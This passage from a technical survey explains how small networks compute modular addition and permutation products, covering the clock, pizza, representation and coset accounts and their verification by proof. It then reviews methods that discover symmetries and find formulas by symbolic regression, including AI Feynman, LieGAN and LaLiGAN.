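Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is largest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

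For 2 + 4 modulo 5, w is 72°. The number 2 is at 144°, with cosine −0.809 and sine 0.588, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The formulas give

$$(-0.809)(0.309) - (0.588)(-0.951) = 0.309$$

$$(0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.951$$

These are the cosine and sine of 72°, which is the position of 1. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the answer is 1.

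If the 113 numbers were placed in order around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998. The network instead used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score −1.97.

The evidence for this account is strong. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were significant in the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for its input tokens), and the later layers used five of them. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of these five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits over all input pairs and all possible answers.

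Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which delete part of a network's calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The network was therefore also computing something that did not help it answer correctly. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with quadratic formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

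These formulas are short and pass a demanding test, but people chose their form, and a computer only fitted the coefficients. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger networks would require automation.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can solve the same task in another way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other had fixed, equal attention weights, so its attention layer could only add information from the two inputs. The clock multiplies a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, which is easy with ordinary attention but harder without it.

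The network with fixed attention used an algorithm that they call the pizza. It places a and b on a circle as before, but then takes the midpoint between them:

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the required angle, or exactly opposite it. The network has to double the midpoint's angle, which gives the same result in both cases because doubling a half-turn makes a full turn. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.

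For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.18), at an angle of 216°. Doubling the angle gives 432°, or 72°, which is the position of 1. The approximation with absolute values gives about 75°, which is still closest to the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm works badly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and has no clear direction. The pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three, although a footnote in the paper gives the latter figure as 99.7%. With three circles, the clock network was right on every pair.

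On a single circle, the two algorithms give these logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the rest to noise. Fitting the clock formula to the logits of a network that followed the pizza formula exactly would still give an R² of about 0.81, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on a − b. Nanda and colleagues reported 95%, well above this, which supports their account of their own network.

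Zhong and colleagues also compared the gradients of the logits with respect to the two input embeddings. These are identical in the pizza algorithm but generally different in the clock algorithm. Their average similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The researchers used measures like this one to classify many more networks automatically, but only after they had worked out both algorithms by hand.

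The networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the strength of attention gradually increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may combine the two, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Later researchers disagree about how much this variety matters. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that these networks converge on the same algorithm and geometry across architectures, random seeds and training settings. If so, the clock and the pizza may be two versions of one solution, but their logits still require different formulas. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry (periodic features and angle-addition formulas) in an image generator trained to add numbers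 shown as pictures.

### From clocks to permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 permutations of five cards, and they form a group in which combining two members means doing one shuffle after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. If you swap the first two cards of ABC and then reverse the row, you get CAB, but if you reverse the row first, you get BCA. Below, ab means shuffle b followed by shuffle a.

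Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to permutations and other groups. They used group representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices mirrors the group's operation. (A group representation is not the same thing as a network's internal representation, which is the way it encodes information in its activations.) On a clock, each number's matrix is a rotation:

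$$\rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(wa) & -\sin(wa) \\ \sin(wa) & \cos(wa) \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives ρ(a + b), and the entries of the product are the angle-addition formulas. The trace of ρ(a), the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2cos(wa). Mathematicians call this trace the representation's character. The character is largest for the identity, the group element that changes nothing.

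For five cards, each permutation has a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose trace is the number of cards that stay in place. These matrices form a representation that splits into a trivial part, which is the same for every permutation, and a 4 × 4 part, the standard representation, whose trace is one less. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. Another representation, the sign representation, assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

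Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the character of abc⁻¹, the permutation that undoes c and then performs ab. The standard character is one less than the number of cards this permutation leaves in place, which is also the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place. The correct answer leaves all five cards in place and scores 5 − 1 = 4, while a wrong answer leaves at most three in place and scores at most 2.

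In a network with one hidden layer, the standard and sign characters together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only these two characters as logits reduced the test loss by 70%. Deleting the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

However, the standard representation of ab accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons associated with it. Terms that depended on a or b alone accounted for 77%, but deleting them did not change the loss. This would be a problem for symbolic regression on these neurons, because a formula can improve its fit most by describing the terms that the network does not need.

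Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in two architectures and seven groups. But the representations a network learned varied with the random seed, even when the group, architecture and training data were the same. A formula extracted from one network might therefore use a different representation from the one needed for another.

### The rival account by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets, which are the sets you get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation. For example, with five cards, the 24 permutations that leave card 1 in place form a subgroup, and the 24 that move it to place 2 form one of its cosets.

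A neuron might check whether ab, which applies shuffle b and then shuffle a, moves the card in place 1 to place 5. This happens only if b moves the card to the place from which a moves a card to place 5. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place from which a reaches place 5 and subtracts the value of the place to which b moves the card. The result is zero exactly when the two places are the same.

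Suppose b moves the card to place 2, and a moves the card in place 2 to place 5. The neuron computes 2 − 2 = 0. If a instead moves the card in place 1 to place 5, the neuron computes 4 − 2 = 2, which rules out every answer that sends card 1 to place 5. If a moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, which a ReLU unit turns into zero. Other neurons, for instance one with the signs reversed, have to detect these cases. The 25 pairs of starting and final places are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

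Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons in 228 networks took values that depended at least partly on cosets, and most matched the cosets almost perfectly. When they deleted the non-matching neurons from 128 networks trained on five items, accuracy stayed the same in 126 and fell to 98% and 99% in the other two.

They also changed the networks in ways that should help or harm performance if their account was right. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input reduced it to zero, but reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an absolute value, which makes them positive, reduced the average loss from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth.

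Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the logits match characters because the network counts how many cosets contain both ab and c. For the cosets in the card example, this count is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, which equals the standard character plus one. The two accounts can therefore predict the same logits, up to a constant, from different calculations. Symbolic regression on the logits alone could find that formula but could not show which calculation the network uses.

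### A joint account, tested by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices in the networks permute a small set of vectors. For permutations of four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five items, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

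For the standard representation of five items, their formula reduces to a check on each card's middle place. If d holds the five values given to the middle places, the score for an answer c is

$$\text{constant} - \sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\Big[d\big(a^{-1}(c(j))\big) - d\big(b(j)\big)\Big]$$

Here b(j) is the place where b moves card j, and a⁻¹(c(j)) is the intermediate place from which a would move it to c(j). If c is correct, the two are equal for every card, so nothing is subtracted. If c is wrong and the five values are all different, some differences are positive and some are negative, because they add up to zero, and the positive ones lower the score. The ReLU therefore doesn't have to detect every error in every neuron, provided that all 25 neurons use the same five values.

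This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than another representation of the same dimension, a result that had puzzled the researchers. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the standard representation but at least 10² = 100 for the other.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

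Testing all 14,400 input pairs took 2.2 seconds and required no explanation of the network. The program based on the joint account took 0.75 seconds, because the idealised network's symmetry lets the program calculate the margin for every pair from just one. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half the guaranteed accuracy was zero. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also say they could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier account by representations, which does not specify how the ReLU units multiply the matrices.

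A guarantee of zero does not prove that an account is wrong, since the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But many of the failures had a visible cause. In some networks, different neurons used different values for d, and in others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. All the networks, including these, had the neuron patterns that the two earlier teams had described.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, and the results were qualitatively similar to the coset team's. The interventions could have disproved the coset account, but results consistent with it were only weak evidence for it.

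### What symbolic regression would need to be given

No study that ran symbolic regression on these modular-addition or permutation networks has come to light. The closest work is MIPS, for which Michaud and colleagues included a remainder operator in the search. The possible formulas for the network that adds modulo 113 show how much would depend on the variables and operators:

| Target | Supplied to the search | Formula | Nodes |
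|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | a, b and a remainder operator | (a + b) mod 113 | 5 |
| Correct answer | a, b and a "greater than" operator | a + b − 113[a + b > 112] | 11 |
| Logits | a, b, c and cosines | Weighted sum of five terms cos(w(a + b − c)) | 54 |
| One wave in the MLP, apart from its scale | The sines and cosines of wa and wb | cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) | 7 |

The two shortest formulas in raw integers describe the task but not the network's method. The formula for the logits is much longer, and the search would also have to find all five frequencies. PySR could probably find the formula for a wave in the MLP if it were given the sines and cosines, because that formula would then have only three operators.

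If the search has neither a remainder operator nor trigonometric functions, the network's activations may have no short formula. At frequency 42, for example, cos(wa) changes sign 83 times as a goes from 0 to 112, so a polynomial in a would need a degree of at least 83 to match it.

The waves also depend on the order of the inputs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that multiplication modulo 113 has the same Fourier structure as addition, but on a cyclic group of 112 members, because zero is excluded. The activations form regular waves only when they are plotted with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 5, for instance, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. In that order, multiplying by 2 moves each number one step around the circle, so multiplication becomes addition of steps.

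Permutations need even more preparation. If a search receives only an arbitrary number from 1 to 120 for each permutation, there is no reason to expect a short formula. If it receives the place to which each permutation sends each card, the standard character is the number of matches minus one. Supplying those variables builds in the fact that the inputs are permutations, which is most of what the search would otherwise have to discover.

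*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) says that in the earlier studies of modular addition and group multiplication, the solution was already well known and the researchers provided evidence that the network had learned it. This is true of the underlying mathematics but not of every algorithm. Nobody had described the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it, though they still relied on knowing that the numbers belonged on a circle.

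Even when the group is known, the usual waves may not fit. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if the main patterns in its embeddings were almost pure waves. By this strict standard, 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers were circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for future work.

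## Finding structure when no symmetry group is known

Researchers studying how networks do modular addition knew from the start that the numbers belonged on a circle. For most scientific data, and most networks, nobody knows the symmetry group in advance. A program might find the symmetries first and then use them to choose variables for symbolic regression, but this search is poorly defined until someone restricts which transformations count as symmetries.

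### Every smooth function has symmetries

Think of a function of two variables as the height of a landscape. A hiker who follows a contour line stays at the same height, whatever the shape of the hills. If every point slides along its own contour, the function keeps all its values. This works near any point where the gradient is not zero. The direction of the slide at (x, y) is

$$v = \left(-\frac{\partial f}{\partial y},\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)$$

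and ∇f · v is zero for every f, because its two terms cancel. A program that may use any smooth transformation will therefore find a symmetry in a law of physics, but also in a smooth network with random weights. With more variables, the contours become surfaces and there are more directions in which to slide.

The speed of the motion is also arbitrary. *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations* (2024) points out that if moving along a set of arrows leaves a function unchanged, so does moving along the same arrows after multiplying their lengths by any other function. One symmetry therefore implies infinitely many others. The paper suggests searching only among combinations of Killing vectors, which generate motions that preserve distances, such as rotations and translations. Other methods allow any linear transformation. Any such restriction assumes something about the symmetry being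 sought.

### Testing a generator

Continuous symmetries are easiest to test through their generators. A rotation of the plane by a small angle ε moves (x, y) to approximately (x − εy, y + εx). The generator of the rotations is the matrix J that gives this small change:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\mathbf{x} = (-y,\ x)$$

Repeating the small step builds up every other rotation. A function f is unchanged by all rotations exactly when

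$$\nabla f \cdot (J\mathbf{x}) = 0$$

at every point. For x² + y², the gradient is (2x, 2y), and the test gives −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the function passes. For x² + 2y², the gradient is (2x, 4y), and the test gives −2xy + 4xy = 2xy, so the function fails.

But if we replace y with Y = √2y, the second function becomes x² + Y², which passes. Its rotational symmetry was hidden by the choice of units for y. We can also find the symmetry without changing the units, by allowing any 2 × 2 matrix as the generator. If the matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the test becomes

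$$2a\,x^2 + (2b + 4c)\,xy + 4d\,y^2 = 0$$

This holds everywhere only if a and d are zero and b = −2c. The generator therefore moves each point in the direction (−2y, x), along an ellipse. So x² + 2y² has no symmetry among rotations, one among linear transformations, and infinitely many among smooth transformations.

### Checking a fixed list

AI Feynman (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), whose exhaustive search MIPS borrowed, looks for a few simple patterns chosen in advance so that it can divide a large symbolic regression problem into smaller ones. For example, to check whether a function depends only on the difference between two variables, it adds the same amount to both and sees whether the output changes. The data rarely contain the right pairs of points, so AI Feynman first trains a network on the data and runs the checks on the network's predictions.

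For each pair of variables, it tests whether their difference, sum, product or ratio can replace them. It accepts a replacement if the predictions change by less than seven times the network's error on held-out data. It also tests whether the function separates into two parts with no variables in common. For a product of one part in x and another in y, it holds each variable in turn at a fixed value, a for x and b for y, and checks whether

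$$f(x, y)\, f(a, b) = f(x, b)\, f(a, y)$$

For f(x, y) = x²(y + 1), with both fixed values equal to 1, the test at (3, 4) compares f(3, 4) × f(1, 1) = 45 × 2 with f(3, 1) × f(1, 4) = 18 × 5. Both equal 90, as expected for a function of x times a function of y. For x + y, the two products are 7 × 2 = 14 and 4 × 5 = 20, so x + y cannot be written in that form.

*A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) illustrates the whole procedure with the heat flow through the wall of a pipe,

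$$\frac{2\pi\kappa L\,(T_1 - T_2)}{\ln(r_1/r_2)}$$

The checks replace the two temperatures with their difference and the two radii with their ratio. They then separate the formula into one factor that depends on length and temperature and another that depends on the radii. A polynomial fit solves the first factor, and a brute-force search solves the second after inverting it, so neither method has to find the full formula.

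Udrescu and Tegmark report that AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, compared with 71 for earlier software. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. They gave it 100,000 data points for each network, along with the physical units of every variable. For Newton's law of gravitation, the units alone reduced nine variables to six before the network was trained.

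The program can find only the kinds of structure it has checks for. It would separate x² + 2y² into a sum, but sin(x² + 2y²) is neither a sum nor a product of separate parts, and no simple combination of x and y can replace them. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extended the checks to structures like this using the gradients of the fitted network. The ratio of the two partial derivatives is x/(2y), because the sine contributes the same factor to both and it cancels, as in Wetzel's method.

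Gradient tests need a very accurate network. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors of about 10% in the second derivatives make the separability test unreliable. The paper uses a network whose derivatives have exact formulas and are hundreds of times more accurate than those of an ordinary network. With this network and a wider range of checks, its program recovered all 120 noiseless equations in a later version of the Feynman benchmark. The benchmark has short formulas, named variables and clean data, which make recovery much easier than it would be inside most networks.

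### Searching for coordinates that reveal a symmetry

Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, kept a list of candidate symmetries but let a network search for the coordinates. For a system that changes over time, the relevant kind of symmetry is equivariance: rotating the state of the system also rotates its rate of change. If f(z) is the rate of change at state z and K is the generator, the search minimises

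$$\ell = \frac{\big\langle\, |\nabla f(z)\,Kz - K f(z)|^2 \,\big\rangle}{\big\langle |z|^2 \big\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over sample points. The loss is zero when the symmetry is exact. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units proposes new coordinates, the program rewrites f in those coordinates, and training changes the network to reduce the loss. The coordinates must be invertible, so that the network cannot succeed by throwing information away.

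One test began with the equations

$$\dot{a} = (1+a)\ln(1+b), \qquad \dot{b} = -(1+b)\ln(1+a)$$

These equations describe a mass on a spring in unhelpful coordinates. With x = 2 ln(1 + a) and p = 2 ln(1 + b), they become ẋ = p and ṗ = −x, which are equivariant under rotation. The program found suitable coordinates, and AI Feynman then converted the network's transformation into a formula.

Liu and Tegmark counted a symmetry as tentatively discovered if the loss fell below 0.001, and by this rule they found every symmetry they looked for in six systems. They had disguised the first three (uniform motion, the spring and a planetary orbit) themselves. In the fourth, a double pendulum with small swings, the program found the two independent modes of oscillation. The other two came from general relativity. For one of these, a non-rotating black hole, the program found a new time coordinate that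 makes space look the same everywhere. Physicists took 17 years after the original solution to discover this coordinate.

Liu and Tegmark helped the program a lot by giving it exact equations instead of measurements and specifying which symmetries to look for. For the black hole, they also built in the known rotational symmetry, so the network had to transform only radius and time.

The freedom to choose coordinates can also make a discovery trivial. Near any state where a system is moving, some smooth change of coordinates turns the motion into uniform motion in a straight line, which is unchanged by translation. Finding translational symmetry in a small region therefore reveals nothing about the system. Liu and Tegmark note that infinitely many transformations work equally well for their uniform-motion example.

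The relativity examples are more informative because a change of coordinates cannot remove the curvature of spacetime. The loss fell below the threshold for one model of an expanding universe, which is empty, flat spacetime written in unusual coordinates. It stayed above the threshold for two similar models with different spatial curvature. Because the search can fail in this way, its successes are much better evidence.

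### Learning the generator

Liu and Tegmark suggested making the generators trainable so that the program could find symmetries nobody had listed. If a program already has an accurate function and its gradients, it can solve for the generators directly, as we did for x² + 2y². Each data point gives one linear equation, and the program looks for a matrix that satisfies them all. Ibata and colleagues do this for linear transformations combined with shifts, including changes to the output, which gives 22 unknowns for four input variables.

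For sin(√2x₀ − x₁), the standard checks tried only combinations with small whole-number coefficients, and the nearest direction was off by 0.17 radians (about 10°). Solving for the generator recovered the correct direction almost exactly. For a function without any such symmetry, the method returned no generator at any noise level tested. But ordinary errors in a fitted network's gradients can make the generators inconsistent with one another, so the program also falls back on simpler tests of two variables at a time.

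LieGAN, from Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, needs only examples, without a function fitted to them. Its name comes from Lie groups, which are continuous groups such as the rotations, and from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two components train against each other. In LieGAN, one component transforms real examples and the other, the discriminator D, tries to distinguish the transformed examples from the originals. If it cannot, the transformation may be a symmetry of the data. The training objective is

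$$\min_{L}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x, y) + \log\big(1 - D(gx, gy)\big)\big], \qquad g = \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i L_i\Big)$$

Here x is an input, y is its output, and the matrices Lᵢ are the generators that LieGAN learns. The weights wᵢ are random, so each example undergoes a different transformation g. The matrix g may act differently on x and y, and it leaves y unchanged when y is an invariant quantity. Because the discriminator cannot distinguish unchanged data from real data, a penalty discourages transformations that barely change the data. Another discourages generators that resemble one another.

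LieGAN assumes that the symmetry acts linearly on the measured variables. The user chooses how many generators to learn and how they act on each part of the data. For two bodies orbiting each other, Yang and colleagues used the same kind of 2 × 2 matrix to act on each position and momentum. The learned generator had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the true rotation, where 1 is a perfect match. An adapted version of an earlier method, Augerino, reached 0.488.

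A harder test used two million examples of particle jets. The correct symmetries form the Lorentz group of special relativity, which has six generators: three rotations and three boosts, or changes of velocity. Yang and colleagues allowed LieGAN seven generators. It found approximate versions of all six and used the seventh for a change of scale, which is not in the Lorentz group. LieGAN recovered the group without using its formula, but did not determine how many generators it has. A classifier built with the learned symmetries was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.0% for one given the exact symmetry and 93.4% for a similar one without it.

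A GAN compares distributions, so it can miss a symmetry that the function has. Suppose the output is x² + y², but all the measurements come from the right half of the plane. A rotation leaves the function unchanged but moves some points into the empty half, where the discriminator can easily detect them. Yang and colleagues prove that LieGAN can match the data perfectly with the full symmetry group if the data are spread evenly along the paths the symmetry traces out, but they say real data often do not meet this condition.

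LieGAN did worse in more recent tests. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) tested it on functions whose symmetry combines two rotations in fixed proportions. LieGAN's generators were 65° to 72° away from the correct ones, even when the researchers restricted its search to rotations. The paper's own method had errors below 2.5°. The researchers chose the benchmark themselves, but the size of the gap suggests that LieGAN's success with orbiting bodies doesn't extend to all linear symmetries.

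### Learning the coordinates as well

LaLiGAN combines LieGAN with an autoencoder, so that the symmetry need not be linear in the measured variables. Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, write each transformation of the data as

$$x \ \mapsto\ \psi\big(g\,\phi(x)\big)$$

Here φ is the encoder, ψ is the decoder, and the matrix g acts on the hidden variables between them. The loss is a weighted sum of the GAN objective, applied to the hidden variables, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error:

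$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{GAN}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + w_{\text{recon}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\psi(\phi(x)) - x\|^2$$

A theorem guarantees that this form can approximate a nonlinear symmetry under several conditions. One is that the group must be compact, which allows rotations but rules out unlimited translations. The theorem shows that a suitable encoder exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find it.

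Yang and colleagues describe two ways in which training can go wrong. The encoder may collapse the hidden variables onto a line. For example, if both variables are always equal, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1) looks like a real generator but produces no movement, because it gives zero at every point. The hidden variables may also form a circle that is not centred on zero, which no matrix can rotate into itself. They prevent these failures by forcing the encoder's outputs to differ and subtracting the mean.

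They tested LaLiGAN on a simulated chemical reaction with 10,000 measurements at each moment, a pendulum, and a model of predators and prey. With two hidden variables, the generators were

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & -3.07 \\ 3.05 & -0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5.24 \\ 2.16 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.43 \\ -2.74 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first generator is almost a pure rotation, apart from its speed. The pendulum's generator moves points around the ellipses on which z₁² + 2.43z₂² is constant, so it becomes a rotation after rescaling, like the generator for x² + 2y². For the predators and prey, the average violation of the symmetry was 0.030, compared with 0.084 for LieGAN. For the pendulum, it was 0.0040, compared with 0.0063.

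The triviality argument makes these results look less surprising. The rotations move each state along its own trajectory, and any system whose law does not change with time has a symmetry of this kind. LaLiGAN's achievement was to find coordinates in which the motion is a rotation. When Yang and colleagues allowed a second generator for the predator-prey system, it moved states to trajectories with a different energy, which is more informative about the system.

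The new coordinates did simplify some equations. For the chemical reaction, SINDy returned

$$\dot{z}_1 = 0.91 z_2, \qquad \dot{z}_2 = -0.91 z_1$$

The SINDy autoencoder, which looks for sparse equations without using symmetry, did about as well as LaLiGAN with two hidden variables. With three, one more than necessary, its equations had many quadratic terms, while LaLiGAN's stayed linear and gave better long-term predictions. Symmetry therefore helped most when the number of hidden variables was not ideal.

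Yang and colleagues also obtained linear equations for the pendulum, but these can only be approximately right. A linear equation of this kind gives every swing the same period, whereas a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, and changing coordinates cannot change a period. The original equation, which contains a sine, is longer but exact.

### Using a symmetry to shorten the search

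Once a program has a generator, it can exclude every equation that violates the symmetry. *Symmetry-Informed Governing Equation Discovery* (Yang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition as Liu and Tegmark, but fixes the symmetry and treats the equation as unknown. If the equation is a combination of library terms, as in SINDy, and the symmetry is linear, the condition becomes a set of linear equations for the coefficients.

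For two variables and a library of 1, x, y, x², xy and y², SINDy has to fit 12 coefficients. If the law is equivariant under rotation, it must have the form

$$\dot{x} = ax - by, \qquad \dot{y} = bx + ay$$

and only a and b remain. For symmetries that are not linear, or that a network has learned, Yang and colleagues add a penalty for violating the symmetry. This version also works with evolutionary searches like PySR's. In their experiments on noisy simulations, methods with symmetry recovered the correct equations significantly more often than the same methods without it. When the symmetry was unknown, they learned it with LaLiGAN's approach first.

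A search for a formula can also use a symmetry by working with variables that the symmetry leaves unchanged. A function of two positions in the plane has four coordinates as inputs, but if translations and rotations don't affect it, it depends only on the distance between them. A formula with five two-input operators has six leaves, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, ways to fill them with coordinates and only one way to fill them with the distance. The search also doesn't have to find the formula for distance.

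Hu, Li and Lin (2025) apply this idea to partial differential equations in *Governing Equation Discovery from Data Based on Differential Invariants*. They compute the combinations of variables and derivatives that a given symmetry leaves unchanged and use them as SINDy's library terms. They report a higher success rate than other symmetry-based methods. *Discovering Symbolic Differential Equations with Symmetry Invariants* (2025) applies the same principle to several search methods and reports that it also works with noisy data and imperfect symmetry.

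Imposing a symmetry makes the search easier only if the true law has that symmetry. If the law is x² + 2y² and a researcher imposes rotational symmetry, the search cannot find it. With data spread evenly in every direction, the best it can return is the short, symmetrical but incorrect formula 1.5(x² + y²).

### What these methods miss

Discrete symmetries, such as reflections, have no generator because they cannot be built up from tiny steps. LieGAN found rotations by one-seventh of a turn, with an average error of 0.003 in the matrix. This worked only because these rotations belong to the continuous group of rotations and Yang and colleagues restricted the weights to whole numbers. LieGAN could not find reflections this way. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes separate neural network methods for discrete groups.

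Testing for approximate symmetry requires deciding how much error to accept. For x² + 1.01y², the rotation test gives 0.02xy, which a program could easily mistake for noise. Treating the function as symmetrical might help with prediction, but it would remove a real effect from the formula. Sparse data make such mistakes more likely, and *Machine learning a manifold* (2021) warns that the assumptions built into a test can then produce a false rotational symmetry.

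A symmetry may also depend on the input. Turning a handwritten 8 upside down leaves it an 8, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. LieGAN can learn a limited range of angles, but it uses the same range for every image. Some differential equations have symmetries that involve an arbitrary function, which no finite list of generators can describe. *A model-free method for discovering symmetry in differential equations* (2025) explicitly excludes these because it builds each generator from a fixed set of terms. *LieDiscover* (2026) builds its set of terms during the search, so it relies less on the user's initial choice.

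If the data have no symmetry, LieGAN still returns as many generators as the user requested, and its penalty on transformations that change nothing pushes them away from zero. The user then has to check whether the generators preserve the data. A method that can return zero generators, such as Ibata and colleagues', is safer for exploring an unfamiliar system.

### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of a network

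LieGAN looks for symmetries in data. LaLiGAN also starts from data, but it finds symmetries in hidden variables because it trains those variables to have them. Neither result shows what a different network, trained only to make predictions, has learned from the same data.

Other methods examine a trained network's function. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) shows how to use linear algebra to calculate which continuous symmetries a trained model has, within a chosen set of transformations. AI Feynman and the program by Ibata and colleagues also test a network's function, but they train the network as a stand-in for the data. *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025) gives a theorem that justifies estimating a true function's symmetries from a learned approximation.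 Someone interpreting the network would instead treat any difference between the learned function and the true one as part of what the network has learned.

These tests work on hidden units as well as the output, because each unit is also a function of the input. But many networks use ReLU units, which make the function linear within each of many small regions. Inside a region, translations in most directions leave the function unchanged, whatever the network has learned. The second derivatives are also zero there, so a test that relies on them would indicate that the inputs contribute separately, even if the network multiplies them. AI Feynman avoided this problem by training networks with smooth units, as did Liu and Tegmark.

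Looking for symmetries among the activations requires a choice of coordinates, which the network's behaviour does not determine. A linear change of coordinates T turns a generator L into TLT⁻¹ but preserves its eigenvalues. The pendulum's generator has eigenvalues of about ±3.4i, and an imaginary pair like this indicates a rotation in any linear coordinates. A researcher could therefore recognise a rotation among the activations without knowing which combination of units represents which quantity. But if the network stores the quantities nonlinearly, the symmetry may be nonlinear in all of these coordinates.

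Krippendorf and Syvaeri had earlier looked for symmetries in a network's embedding layers, but Yang and colleagues note in the LieGAN paper that this required manually defining a classification task and choosing how to measure distances between the embeddings. The other experiments described here either trained hidden variables to have a symmetry or tested a function of named inputs. They do not show that a program can take an ordinary network's activations, discover an unknown symmetry and use it to find a formula.

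## Formulas found in networks trained on scientific data

Scientific data often come with no known formula against which to check an extracted one. Researchers can still test the extracted formula on held-out data or outside the range used to fit it, check whether it agrees with established theory, or wait for new observations to confirm it.

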